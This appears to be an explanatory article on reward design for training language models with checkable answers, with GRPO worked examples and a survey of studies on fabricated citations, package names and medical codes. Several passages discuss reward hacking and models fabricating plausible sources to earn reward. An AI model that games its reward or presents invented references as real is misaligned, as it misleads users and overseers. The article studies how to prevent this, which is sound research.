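# Reward design against made-up outputs in training with checkable answers

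## Made-up names and training on checkable answers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes produce names of papers, software packages, medical codes or molecules that look right but refer to nothing. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. A program scores each attempt, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that score highly. Models still make up names after this training. One way developers can address the problem is through reward design, which means choosing what the program gives points for.

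A fabricated output is a well-formed name, identifier or reference that corresponds to nothing real. For example, a doctor might ask a model for a source and get authors, a title, a journal, a year and a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for each article. The DOI is correctly formatted, but no publisher registered it and the article doesn't exist. A programmer might ask for code and get a program that imports a package missing from the Python Package Index, the public register from which Python users install software. A hospital might ask for the code of a finding in SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary that gives every clinical concept its own number, and get a number that isn't in the code table.

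### Four outcomes

A model that has to name something can end up in one of four places.

| Outcome | Reference | Software package | Medical code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A real article that supports the statement | A listed package that does the job | The code for the finding in the notes |
| Real but wrong | A real article about something else | A listed package for a different job | A valid code for a different finding |
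| Fabricated | A title and DOI that match no article | A name absent from the index | A number absent from the code table |
| Abstention | A statement that the model has no reliable source | A statement that it knows no suitable package | An empty field, or a request for a human coder |

Researchers in medical coding use their own names to distinguish the two middle rows. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025), a design for coding hospital notes, calls a code outside the official codebook a Type I hallucination and a valid code for a condition the patient does not have a Type II hallucination. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, call the two errors "nonsense" and "misuse".

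A program can catch a fabricated code using only the code table, without the patient's notes or the right answer. This lookup is an existence check, and the table is an authoritative list, a register that people in the field accept as the record of what exists. Catching a valid code for the wrong finding takes either a stored correct answer or a person who reads the notes. With SNOMED CT, a program can often catch a fabricated code even without the table, because each real code ends in a check digit. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found that more than 99% of the fabricated codes had the wrong check digit in most of their test settings.

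References are harder to check, since no single register lists every publication and each part of a reference can be wrong separately. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found a response that gave the correct title of an immunotherapy paper with an identifier that led to an economics paper. They classify such cases as partial matches, separate from fabricated references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, instead classifies a reference by which work it identifies. A real work cited with the wrong year contains an ordinary error, but a real title paired with another work's authors identifies a work that does not exist, so Naboulsi counts it as fabricated. Codes can also go out of date. In the tests by Born and colleagues without a search tool, 3% to 5% of the codes had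 once been valid but are marked inactive in the current table.

Fabricated outputs are not always more harmful than real but wrong ones. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a nonexistent code is easy to detect, while a real code in the wrong place is prone to cause miscoding. That holds wherever somebody runs the check. Where nobody does, fabricated outputs do damage that real but wrong ones do not. A reader who looks up an irrelevant citation finds a paper and can see that it does not fit. An invented citation leads to no paper, and readers who never look it up take it as evidence that a finding exists. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, add that invented references put phantom entries into the citation record and may return as training data for later models. Invented package names are more directly dangerous because an attacker can register the unused name and put malicious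 code under it. A large study of generated code has counted how often an earlier generation of models supplied such names.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had a reference to a nonexistent work. Two years later the figure was one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. The audit cannot show how many of these references came from language models. The researchers also name paper mills and deliberate misconduct as sources, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

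### How often models make names up

Topaz and colleagues made the broadest recent measurement of made-up references. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it without web search. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a title that matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their responses were correct in every field (title, identifier, journal, year and authors).

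Individual models' rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it abstained in 52.1% of its responses. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever abstained and had a rate of 13.0%. The test was hard because in 50 of the 69 passages the reference that the researchers removed was itself a known fabrication, so a fitting real paper may not exist for all of them. But it was also lenient, because Topaz and colleagues did not check whether a real paper supported the passage. Their verifiable references therefore include an unknown number that are real but wrong.

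Other counts from 2026 fall in the same wide range. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercial models on prompts in four academic fields and found fabrication rates from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). The older Claude Haiku 3.5 did better than Haiku 4.5, at 48.8%. These rates are probably a little high, because a web search for a sample of 75 references counted as invented found that 8 were real. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models across 40 areas of computer science and found rates from 14% to 95%. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found a lower rate for the default consumer version on questions from orthopaedic guidelines. It fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%), though fewer than half of all the references were correct in every detail.

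Making a model's answers more accurate does not ensure that its references are reliable. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 scored at expert level on a postgraduate orthopaedic examination, but that a third of its references were invented or misrepresented their source. These bad references accompanied both correct and incorrect answers.

Born and colleagues provide the most informative figures on made-up medical codes. They gave hospital discharge summaries to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models wrote SNOMED CT codes from memory, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes they produced did not exist. When each distinct code is counted once, the share rises to between 19% and 55%, because most made-up codes appear only a few times while common real codes recur. The models made up many of these codes for short laboratory abbreviations such as MCV and WBC, even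 though valid codes were usually available.

When Born and colleagues had the models choose from five candidates that a search had found in the vocabulary, GPT-5.2 invented no codes and the two Claude models invented one each. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) reports similar results for most of 33 models on primary-care codes. But in the SNOMED CT test, the share of GPT-5.2's answers that were correct fell from 72% to 16%, even though nearly every code was now real. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they used that system to relabel the test data, so their comparisons of accuracy between products are unreliable. Their figures on whether codes exist are much less affected because they depend on a published code table.

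Lehmann and colleagues saw a milder version of the same thing with GPT-5 and German procedure codes. They gave it 100 operative reports of one type of brain surgery from one hospital. With no supporting material, it coded 44 reports correctly and produced 105 hallucinations, counting both nonsense and misuse. With the official catalogue attached, hallucinations fell to 51, but the number of correctly coded reports stayed at 44. When they also supplied coding rules and sample phrases, it coded 86 reports correctly and produced 6 hallucinations.

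The most quoted figures are still those of Walters and Wilder, who found in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were made up. They asked for short literature reviews, so comparing their 18% with the 35.3% of Topaz and colleagues doesn't show that models have got worse. Within a single test, newer models did better. GPT-4o gave a real paper with a working identifier in 47.1% of responses, GPT-5.5 in 75.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.6%. Some of the errors are now in the details. Across all 26 models, only about half of the references to real papers had the right authors, typically because invented co-authors followed a correct first author. Abstaining at a noticeable rate is also new, though only two of the 26 models did so in more than 3% of responses.

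### Training with a verifier

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a learned judge scores each output. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a well-documented case, the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

Each round of training starts from a prompt, such as a line from a discharge summary with the instruction to give its SNOMED CT code. The trainers already have the correct code, called the gold answer. The model writes several complete outputs for the prompt, called rollouts, which differ because the model draws its words at random from a probability distribution. A verifier, the program that checks an output and returns all or part of the reward, compares the final answer in each rollout with the gold answer. A match might earn 1 and anything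 else 0. The update then slightly changes the model's weights to make well-rewarded rollouts more likely.

DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions in each step and drawing 16 rollouts for each question. The verifier read mathematics answers from a prescribed place, such as a box, and ran programming answers against test cases. A second, equally weighted part of the reward went to outputs in the required format.

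To turn rewards into an update, Guo and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The score is the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. A rollout with a reward above the group's mean has a positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of its words. A negative advantage lowers that probability, and an advantage of zero pushes it in neither direction.

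Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts give the right code and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If 15 are correct, the one failure gets −3.87 and each success gets +0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

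The formula uses only reward differences within the group, so adding the same bonus to every rollout changes nothing. It gives the whole rollout one advantage, so a made-up reference halfway through the reasoning gets the same advantage as the final answer. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing an output's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version of itself.

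A verifier checks only what it was programmed to check, so a model can score well on the reward while doing badly at what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, and it is why Guo and colleagues did not use learned judges for their reasoning tasks. When they later trained on human preferences, they used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that using it for longer could lead to hacking.

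Naboulsi asks whether models fabricate citations because training rewards answers that look sourced, even if they aren't. The difference shows only when someone checks. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because fabrication rises sharply after post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant), but models could also just be obeying requests for sources. To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and see how the citations change.

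### Five views on what to do

The simplest proposal is that the verifier should only compare the output with the gold answer, since a fabricated answer fails that comparison anyway. A second would add an existence penalty, which lowers the reward when the model gives a name that is not on the authoritative list. Others think checking that a name exists is not enough and want the reward to depend on whether the source supports the claim. A fourth proposal is to reward abstention, so that the model gets more reward for admitting ignorance than for a bad guess. A fifth is to restrict the model as it generates text, so that it can complete only names on the list.

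## Scoring only against the gold answer

The main argument for scoring only against the gold answer is that a gold answer names something real, so a fabricated name can never match it. If the right answer to a prompt is one particular SNOMED CT code, an invented code and a valid code for another disease both earn nothing. A model that learns to give the right answer will therefore stop inventing names. Developers also don't have to keep a register of real names up to date or decide how many points to deduct for an invented one.

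Comparing an output with the gold answer also takes little computing power, and a model can do little to exploit it. Guo and colleagues kept learned judges out of DeepSeek's reasoning training because of reward hacking. They add that retraining such judges takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. Trained only with rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. Extra reward terms can have drawbacks even when they work. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for keeping to one language because the earlier model had mixed English and Chinese. The outputs became easier to read, but the model's performance fell slightly.

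Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, give some direct evidence that training towards a stored answer reduces made-up output. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to turn clauses of Singapore's building regulations into code skeletons, which list the classes and functions a compliance-checking program needs without their contents. They had 732 pairs of regulation and skeleton from a working project and kept 68 for testing. They first trained the model to imitate the reference skeletons (supervised fine-tuning), then applied GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt.

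The main reward was the Jaccard similarity between the generated skeleton and the reference, which is the number of components they share divided by the number of distinct components across both. If the reference contains A, B and C and the output contains A, B and D, they share two components out of four, so the reward is 0.5. After 2,000 training steps, the mean number of classes and functions in an output but not in its reference had fallen from 21.60 to 18.60, and the median from 15 to 14. The fall was statistically significant across the 68 test regulations.

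It was also modest, at about 14%, and the count comes from a single training run. An "invented" function here is one that the reference lacks, which does not prove it was made up, because a skeleton defines its own functions and there is no register to check them against. Besides the Jaccard reward, which compared the output with the gold answer, Shi and colleagues subtracted 1 point for code that Python could not parse and 3 points for very short outputs that missed the reference length. When they removed these two penalties, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps and produced broken definitions or a single empty function. When they kept the penalties but removed the Jaccard reward, the model did not improve.

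### One zero for every kind of error

Suppose a model produces four rollouts for a prompt that asks for a medical code. One is correct, one is a real code for another condition, and two are invented. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A quarter of the rollouts are correct, as in the earlier example with 16 rollouts, so the advantages are again about +1.73 for the correct one and −0.58 for each of the others. The update raises the probability of the correct code and penalizes the other three equally. Replacing an invented code with a real code for the wrong condition therefore doesn't increase the reward.

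This matters because models still give some wrong answers after training, and the mix of errors can change independently of accuracy. In the SNOMED CT test, for example, GPT-5.2 stopped inventing codes when it had to choose from a list of candidates, but it was right far less often. A reward that only compares answers with the gold code would reflect the drop in accuracy but not the end of the invented codes.

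Even a plain comparison with the gold answer should discourage invented names, because only a real name can match it. Suppose the model has narrowed a finding down to 20 valid codes and picks one at random. Over many prompts, an average of one such guess in 20 will match the gold answer and score 1, whereas invented codes will always score 0.

Scoring only against the gold answer discourages invention more when the model's valid guesses are more often correct. ICD-10-CM, the American version of the international classification of diseases, has more than 70,000 codes. A model that has learned nothing about a rare code and picks a valid one at random will match the gold answer about once in 70,000 attempts, which is no better in practice than making a code up. The comparison therefore discourages invention where the model has partly learned the answer, but hardly at all where it has not learned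 it.

### When every rollout fails

The model learns nothing from a prompt if all its rollouts are wrong, which is common on hard questions. If each of 16 rollouts has a 5% chance of being correct, all 16 will be wrong 44% of the time, and with a 1% chance, 85% of the time.

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou et al., 2025) describes this problem in the training of ether0, a model that answers chemistry questions with molecular structures. The paper reports that groups with identical rewards could make up as much as 90% of a training batch. That figure includes groups in which every rollout was right, so it overstates the share of questions that every rollout got wrong. Still, many tasks were so hard at the outset that DeepSeek-R1, which supplied example answers for the first stage, succeeded on fewer than 1% of attempts.

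Narayanan and colleagues reduced wasted computing time by keeping a store of problems that had recently produced mixed rewards and drawing part of each batch from it. This also shifts training away from the questions that the model always gets wrong, which presumably account for most of the names it makes up.

Another option is to keep sampling until the rewards in a group differ. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of this in hospital billing, where a 7-billion-parameter model had to assign each hospital stay one of more than 700 codes. Ordinary GRPO reached 38.5% accuracy. Resampling until at least one rollout earned a positive reward gave 39.2%, and resampling until the rewards differed in any way gave 20.3%. Both resampling methods took considerably longer than ordinary GRPO.

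The same experiments suggest why more sampling helps so little. GRPO raised the accuracy of a single attempt by about 10 percentage points, but it lowered the share of cases in which at least one of eight attempts was right. Training had concentrated the model on codes it could already produce, because a reward can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives. The best results after GRPO depended mainly on how many worked examples the model had seen beforehand.

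When every answer in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, and the only part of GRPO's update left is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. That penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, which may restore any tendency to invent names that the reference model had.

Li and Ng (2025) prove in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that if a model always gives the same wrong answer, every sampled reward is zero and so is the gradient, which sets the direction of the update. Training therefore cannot change the model's answer. Their proof covers a simpler algorithm than GRPO, but the two behave alike when every rollout fails. Shi and colleagues saw a related effect in models that had imitated the reference skeletons for 12 or 14 passes through the data. These models produced nearly identical rollouts, and GRPO then improved them very little.

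Li and Ng also argue that training becomes unstable when correct answers are rare. The update is then zero for most samples and large for a few. If the model is right with probability p, the variance of the update is proportional to p(1 − p). This shrinks as p approaches zero, but the average update shrinks faster. The variance divided by the square of the average is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right 1% of the time.

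### Lists of codes

A hospital stay usually needs several codes, so a verifier that demanded a perfect list would return zero nearly every time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, gave partial credit instead. Their reward was the F1 score of each output:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P, the precision, is the share of the model's codes that are in the gold list, and R, the recall, is the share of the gold list that the model found.

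Suppose the gold list is A and B, and the model gives A, B and a code that does not exist. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If the third code is real but wrong, F1 is still 0.8. F1 treats the two errors alike, as does the simple right-or-wrong reward.

In this study, invented codes may have been penalized even less. Wang and colleagues say in their task description that the parser, the program that reads the codes out of the text, drops malformed or invalid codes before scoring. Their description of the reward program mentions only tidying the codes and removing duplicates, so it is unclear whether the filter ran during training. If it did, the reward penalized real but wrong codes and not invented ones.

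| Output (gold list: A, B) | F1 if invented codes count | F1 if the parser drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B and a real but wrong code | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A, B and an invented code | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A only | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A and a real but wrong code | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and an invented code | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The table also shows an advantage of F1, which is that it gives the model some reason to leave out a doubtful code. A model that is sure of A but unsure of the second code scores 0.67 if it gives only A. If it adds a guess, it scores 1 when the guess is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above one in three. A filter that drops invented codes removes this reason for guesses that turn out not to exist.

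The training went well by the usual measures. Wang and colleagues trained two small models on discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. They pooled F1 scores over all test cases. On the full set of codes in the older of their two datasets, the larger model scored at most 5.7% with prompting alone, 45.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and 56.5% after GRPO. The best conventional classifier, which scores every code on a fixed list and so cannot output made-up codes, reached 59.7%. On the newer dataset, GRPO raised the larger model's score from 52.0% to 58.6%, compared with 59.6% for the classifier.

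GRPO helped less with rare codes. When Wang and colleagues averaged the score over codes, so that a rare code counted as much as a common one, the larger model rose from 17.4% to 19.4% on the older dataset, but the smaller model fell from 11.8% to 10.8% on the newer one.

None of these scores shows how many codes the models made up. On the older dataset, the larger model's precision rose from 55.0% to 62.8%, so a smaller share of its codes was wrong. But the same parser prepared the outputs for testing, and if it dropped invalid codes, the precision figure excludes them. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate count of them. They name invalid codes as one reason prompting alone did so badly, so a count before and after GRPO would have been informative.

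### Questions with several right answers

Comparison with one gold answer works best when there is only one right answer, as in a mathematics contest. When the task is to find a source, a dozen papers may support the same statement. Suppose one rollout cites the paper stored as the gold answer, another cites a different paper that supports the claim equally well, and two cite papers that do not exist. The rewards are again 1, 0, 0 and 0. The valid alternative gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the made-up citations, so the update makes it less likely.

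The building regulations give an idea of how common this may be. For one clause about underground walkways, the trained model wrote a function called CheckRuleWidth where the reference had GetLinkwayWidth. Shi and colleagues judge that the two serve the same purpose, but the reward counted them as different. They also cite an earlier study in which human experts who encoded the same rules differed by a Jaccard distance of about 0.63, meaning that they shared only about 37% of their components. The model's distance from the reference was not much larger, at 0.71, though the two measurements are not quite the same. Some of the 18.60 surplus classes and functions per output are probably reasonable alternatives.

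A developer can store several accepted answers, or test an answer's properties instead of comparing it with a stored one, as Narayanan and colleagues do for many of their molecules. Neither is easy for references, because nobody can list in advance every paper that would support a claim.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

An abstention such as "I don't know" does not match the gold answer, so it also earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) base their explanation of made-up facts on this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a grader binary if it gives each output either 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

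Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that have the same knowledge. Model A indicates when it is uncertain and never makes anything up. Model B always guesses when uncertain. Model B scores higher under binary grading, so developers who choose models by score will choose it. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

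Their argument is mainly about tests, but it applies directly to training, because a verifier that returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else is a binary grader. If one of the fabricated rollouts in the group of four had been an abstention, its advantage would still have been −0.58. The update makes abstaining less likely whenever another rollout in the group is right, and has no effect on it when all of them fail. A model that is somewhat willing to admit ignorance at the start should lose that willingness over time. Kalai and colleagues derive the best strategy under a given scoring rule, but do not measure how closely actual training runs follow it. Their result does show that a gold-only reward contains nothing that would teach a model to abstain, and rewards that score abstention separately are a different proposal.

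Kalai and colleagues also explain where made-up facts come from. Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, and it has little to go on for an article's DOI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

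They prove a lower limit on such errors by turning the text generator into a classifier. Take every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability and label it valid, and label the rest invalid. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least about twice the error rate of this classifier, apart from some correction terms. Where there is no pattern to learn, the classifier must do badly, so the writer must make errors too. For arbitrary facts, the result is:

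error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit its training text. For birthdays, m is 364 and N is very large, so the two middle terms are small. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the text, a model whose probabilities fit well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

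The limit applies only to models whose probabilities fit the text. A model that looks answers up in a database and says "I don't know" when it finds none makes no such errors, and its δ is large. Later training can move a model toward this behavior, so Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. But that training has to reward saying "I don't know" over giving a wrong answer, which right-or-wrong scoring doesn't do.

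### Made-up names outside the final answer

A fabricated name can't match the gold answer, but many fabricated names appear in the supporting text, which the verifier doesn't check. Suppose a question asks for the dose of a drug and the gold answer is a number. A rollout gives the right dose and supports it with an article that doesn't exist. The verifier compares the number and returns 1. GRPO then raises the probability of every word in the rollout, including the invented title. This combination occurs in practice, as in the orthopaedic examination where GPT-5 attached invented references to correct answers.

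*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) argues that existing methods of reasoning training focus on whether the answer is correct and largely overlook false statements in the reasoning that leads to it. To measure the consequences, Li and Ng compared six pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a related one with reasoning training, on three tests of whether answers are true. Two of those pairs appear below, along with two OpenAI models whose results they also report. The figures are percentages of truthful or correct answers, so higher is better.

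| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Li and Ng conclude that reasoning training sharply increases hallucination. They also read 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. They say this happens because rewarding only the final answer gives the model no signal about these steps. They add that a model has to keep its outputs varied to find the rare answers that earn a reward, and that varied outputs contain more falsehoods. They present this last point as a theorem, but it is closer to a plausible argument, since it assumes the need for variety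 that it sets out to establish.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the six reasoning models were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and never went through reinforcement learning. Their scores are also suspiciously low. On HaluEval-QA, the model picks the true answer out of two, so random guessing would score 50%. A score of 11.6% suggests that many outputs failed for some reason other than wrong answers, perhaps because they contained no usable choice. The OpenAI pair moved in the opposite direction. All three tests concern true and false answers in general, so they do not show how often the models invented names.

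Other evidence contradicts the conclusion. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that models generally hallucinate less after the full sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RLVR. DeepSeek's own figures fit this finding better. When Guo and colleagues tested successive versions of DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of correct answers rose from 17.8% after the first round of imitation to 28.2% after the reinforcement learning that followed. Part of this gain was probably recovery of accuracy lost during imitation, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped that step, scored 30.3%. The figures also don't show how many of the remaining answers were invented and how many were abstentions. The claim that gold-only training makes models hallucinate more in general is therefore unproven, but the reward's design does mean that it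 can reinforce an invented name next to a correct answer.

Li and Ng address this by also scoring the reasoning. They split it into sentences, and a second model compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. Li and Ng add the average score to the reward for the final answer. They also adjust the advantage of individual sentences, making it negative for contradicted sentences in a rollout with a positive advantage and positive for supported sentences in a rollout with a negative advantage.

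With this method, a small Qwen model rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on a set of mathematics problems. It did better on both than the same model trained with GRPO on final answers alone. The gain suggests that the missing signal about the reasoning matters. But Li and Ng needed a learned judge and a source text for each factual question, and the gold-only reward was attractive mainly because it required neither.

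### Why correct examples are not enough

Training a program on gold answers alone cannot, in general, teach it to tell real names from made-up ones. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* by showing that detecting hallucinations is equivalent to a classical problem called language identification. In that problem, a learner sees one example after another from an unknown language, which can be any set of strings, and has to work out which of a known collection of languages it is. Theorists have long known that correct examples alone are not enough for most collections, and because the two problems are equivalent, the same limit applies to hallucination detection.

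For example, suppose a program is trained only on registered DOIs. These examples fit both the hypothesis that only registered DOIs are valid and the hypothesis that every correctly formatted string is valid. No number of them will rule out the second hypothesis, and a program that follows it will accept every correctly formatted fake. A single correctly formatted string labelled "not registered" refutes it. Karbasi and colleagues prove that with labelled errors of this kind, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages.

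These results are about what a method can guarantee, and a detector without a guarantee may still be useful. But they help show what a gold-only reward lacks. A zero from the verifier means only that the output is not the stored answer. Wrong answers get a zero whether they name real papers or invented ones, so a model cannot learn from it which names exist. A lookup in a complete register can label any name as real or invented, whether or not that name is the answer to the question.

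## Adding a penalty for things that do not exist

Trainers who hold the second view add a separate penalty to the reward for names that do not exist, so a model that makes up a name loses reward in addition to missing the point for a correct answer. A lookup can show that a name is made up, but it cannot confirm that a real name is the right answer.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the same imbalance in agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as phone calls on someone's behalf. A program can easily detect a bad move, such as a call outside business hours, but it can't confirm that the agent is making progress. The paper concludes that trainers should use reliable checks mainly to penalize bad moves and use the outcome reward to encourage task completion.

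The simplest reward of this kind assigns a value to each of the four outcomes: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a real but wrong answer, −*L* for a fabricated answer and *a* for an abstention. *L* is the size of the existence penalty, and the trainer chooses *a*. If both are zero, this is the same as the gold-only reward.

The penalty matters most where the gold-only reward is weakest. Under the gold-only reward, a model that knows nothing about a rare ICD-10-CM code gains about 1/70,000 of a point per attempt by picking a valid code at random instead of inventing one. With a penalty of L = 1, it gains slightly more than a full point, because an invented code now loses 1 point even if the model had no chance of finding the right one.

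### When answering beats abstaining

A model that answers gets, on average,

1 × p(correct) + 0 × p(real but wrong) − L × p(fabricated)

and a model that abstains gets a for certain. Answering is therefore better when

p(correct) − L × p(fabricated) > a

With L = 0 and a = 0, this holds whenever the model has any chance of being right, so a gold-only reward favours guessing. Raising either L or a gives abstaining the higher expected reward on some questions.

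In the biomedical reference test by Topaz and colleagues, the models first released in 2026 gave a fully correct reference in 31.8% of responses and a fabricated one in 35.3%. With L = 1 and a = 0, a model with these rates would average 0.318 − 0.353 = −0.035 per response and would do slightly better by never giving a reference. With L = 0.5, it would average about +0.14 and would do better to keep answering. One published citation reward gives fabrications double weight, which would favour abstaining even more on a test this hard. But a model that can tell to some extent which references it knows can give those and abstain on the rest, and trainers hope the penalty will teach it to do this.

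The existence penalty alone does not discourage a third option, which is to name something that certainly exists but probably isn't the answer. This earns at least 0, so it is never worse than abstaining if abstaining also earns 0. A model that has narrowed a finding down to 20 valid codes averages 0.05 by picking one of them. To make it abstain, the trainer has to set the abstention reward a above 0.05 or penalize real but wrong answers too.

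### What the penalty does to an update

In the earlier group of four rollouts, one was correct, one was real but wrong and two were fabricated. With L = 1, their rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so the advantages are about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Under the gold-only reward, the real but wrong answer and the fabricated ones all had an advantage of −0.58. The penalty separates them, but it also gives the real but wrong answer a positive advantage, so the update makes that answer more likely.

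How far this goes depends on L:

| L | Correct | Real but wrong | Each fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.25 | +1.70 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| 0.5 | +1.63 | 0.00 | −0.82 |
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |
| 10 | +1.09 | +0.90 | −1.00 |

A real but wrong answer earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative. The mean is negative when L times the number of fabricated rollouts exceeds the number of correct ones, which is the condition for abstaining at a = 0 with counts in place of probabilities. With a very large penalty, such as L = 10, the update pushes almost as hard towards any real code as towards the correct one. This could be a bad trade-off in hospital coding, since Lehmann and colleagues warn that nonexistent codes are easy to detect but misplaced real ones are not.

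A group may also contain no correct answer, for example two real but wrong answers and two fabricated ones. A gold-only reward gives all four a zero, so there is no update. With the penalty, the rewards are 0, −1, −1 and 0, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the model learns something from a question it cannot answer. But each real but wrong answer gets an advantage of +1, more than three times what the wrong answer got in the group that contained a correct one.

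Changing the reward values does not remove this effect. Any L above zero gives the same four advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Giving a real but wrong answer −0.5 doesn't help either, since rewards of −0.5, −1, −1 and −0.5 also become advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Li and Shi describe this division as common but not universal, and trainers can leave it out. The advantages are then +L/2 and −L/2, so a small penalty has a small effect. If all four rollouts are fabricated, they all earn −L and the group again provides no training signal.

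Li and Shi state the general rule as an equation. Let the reward be R = O + βΦ, where O is the reward for the outcome, Φ an additional term and β its weight. Within a group,

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

In the first example, O is 1, 0, 0, 0 and Φ is 0, 0, −1, −1, with β = 1. The three terms, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.25, add up to 0.6875, the square of 0.83. The covariance is positive because a correct answer is never fabricated, so the penalty and the outcome reward both favor correct answers over fabricated ones. In the group without a correct answer, O doesn't vary, so only the middle term remains. An extra term therefore helps on hard questions only if the model's rollouts differ in what the term measures.

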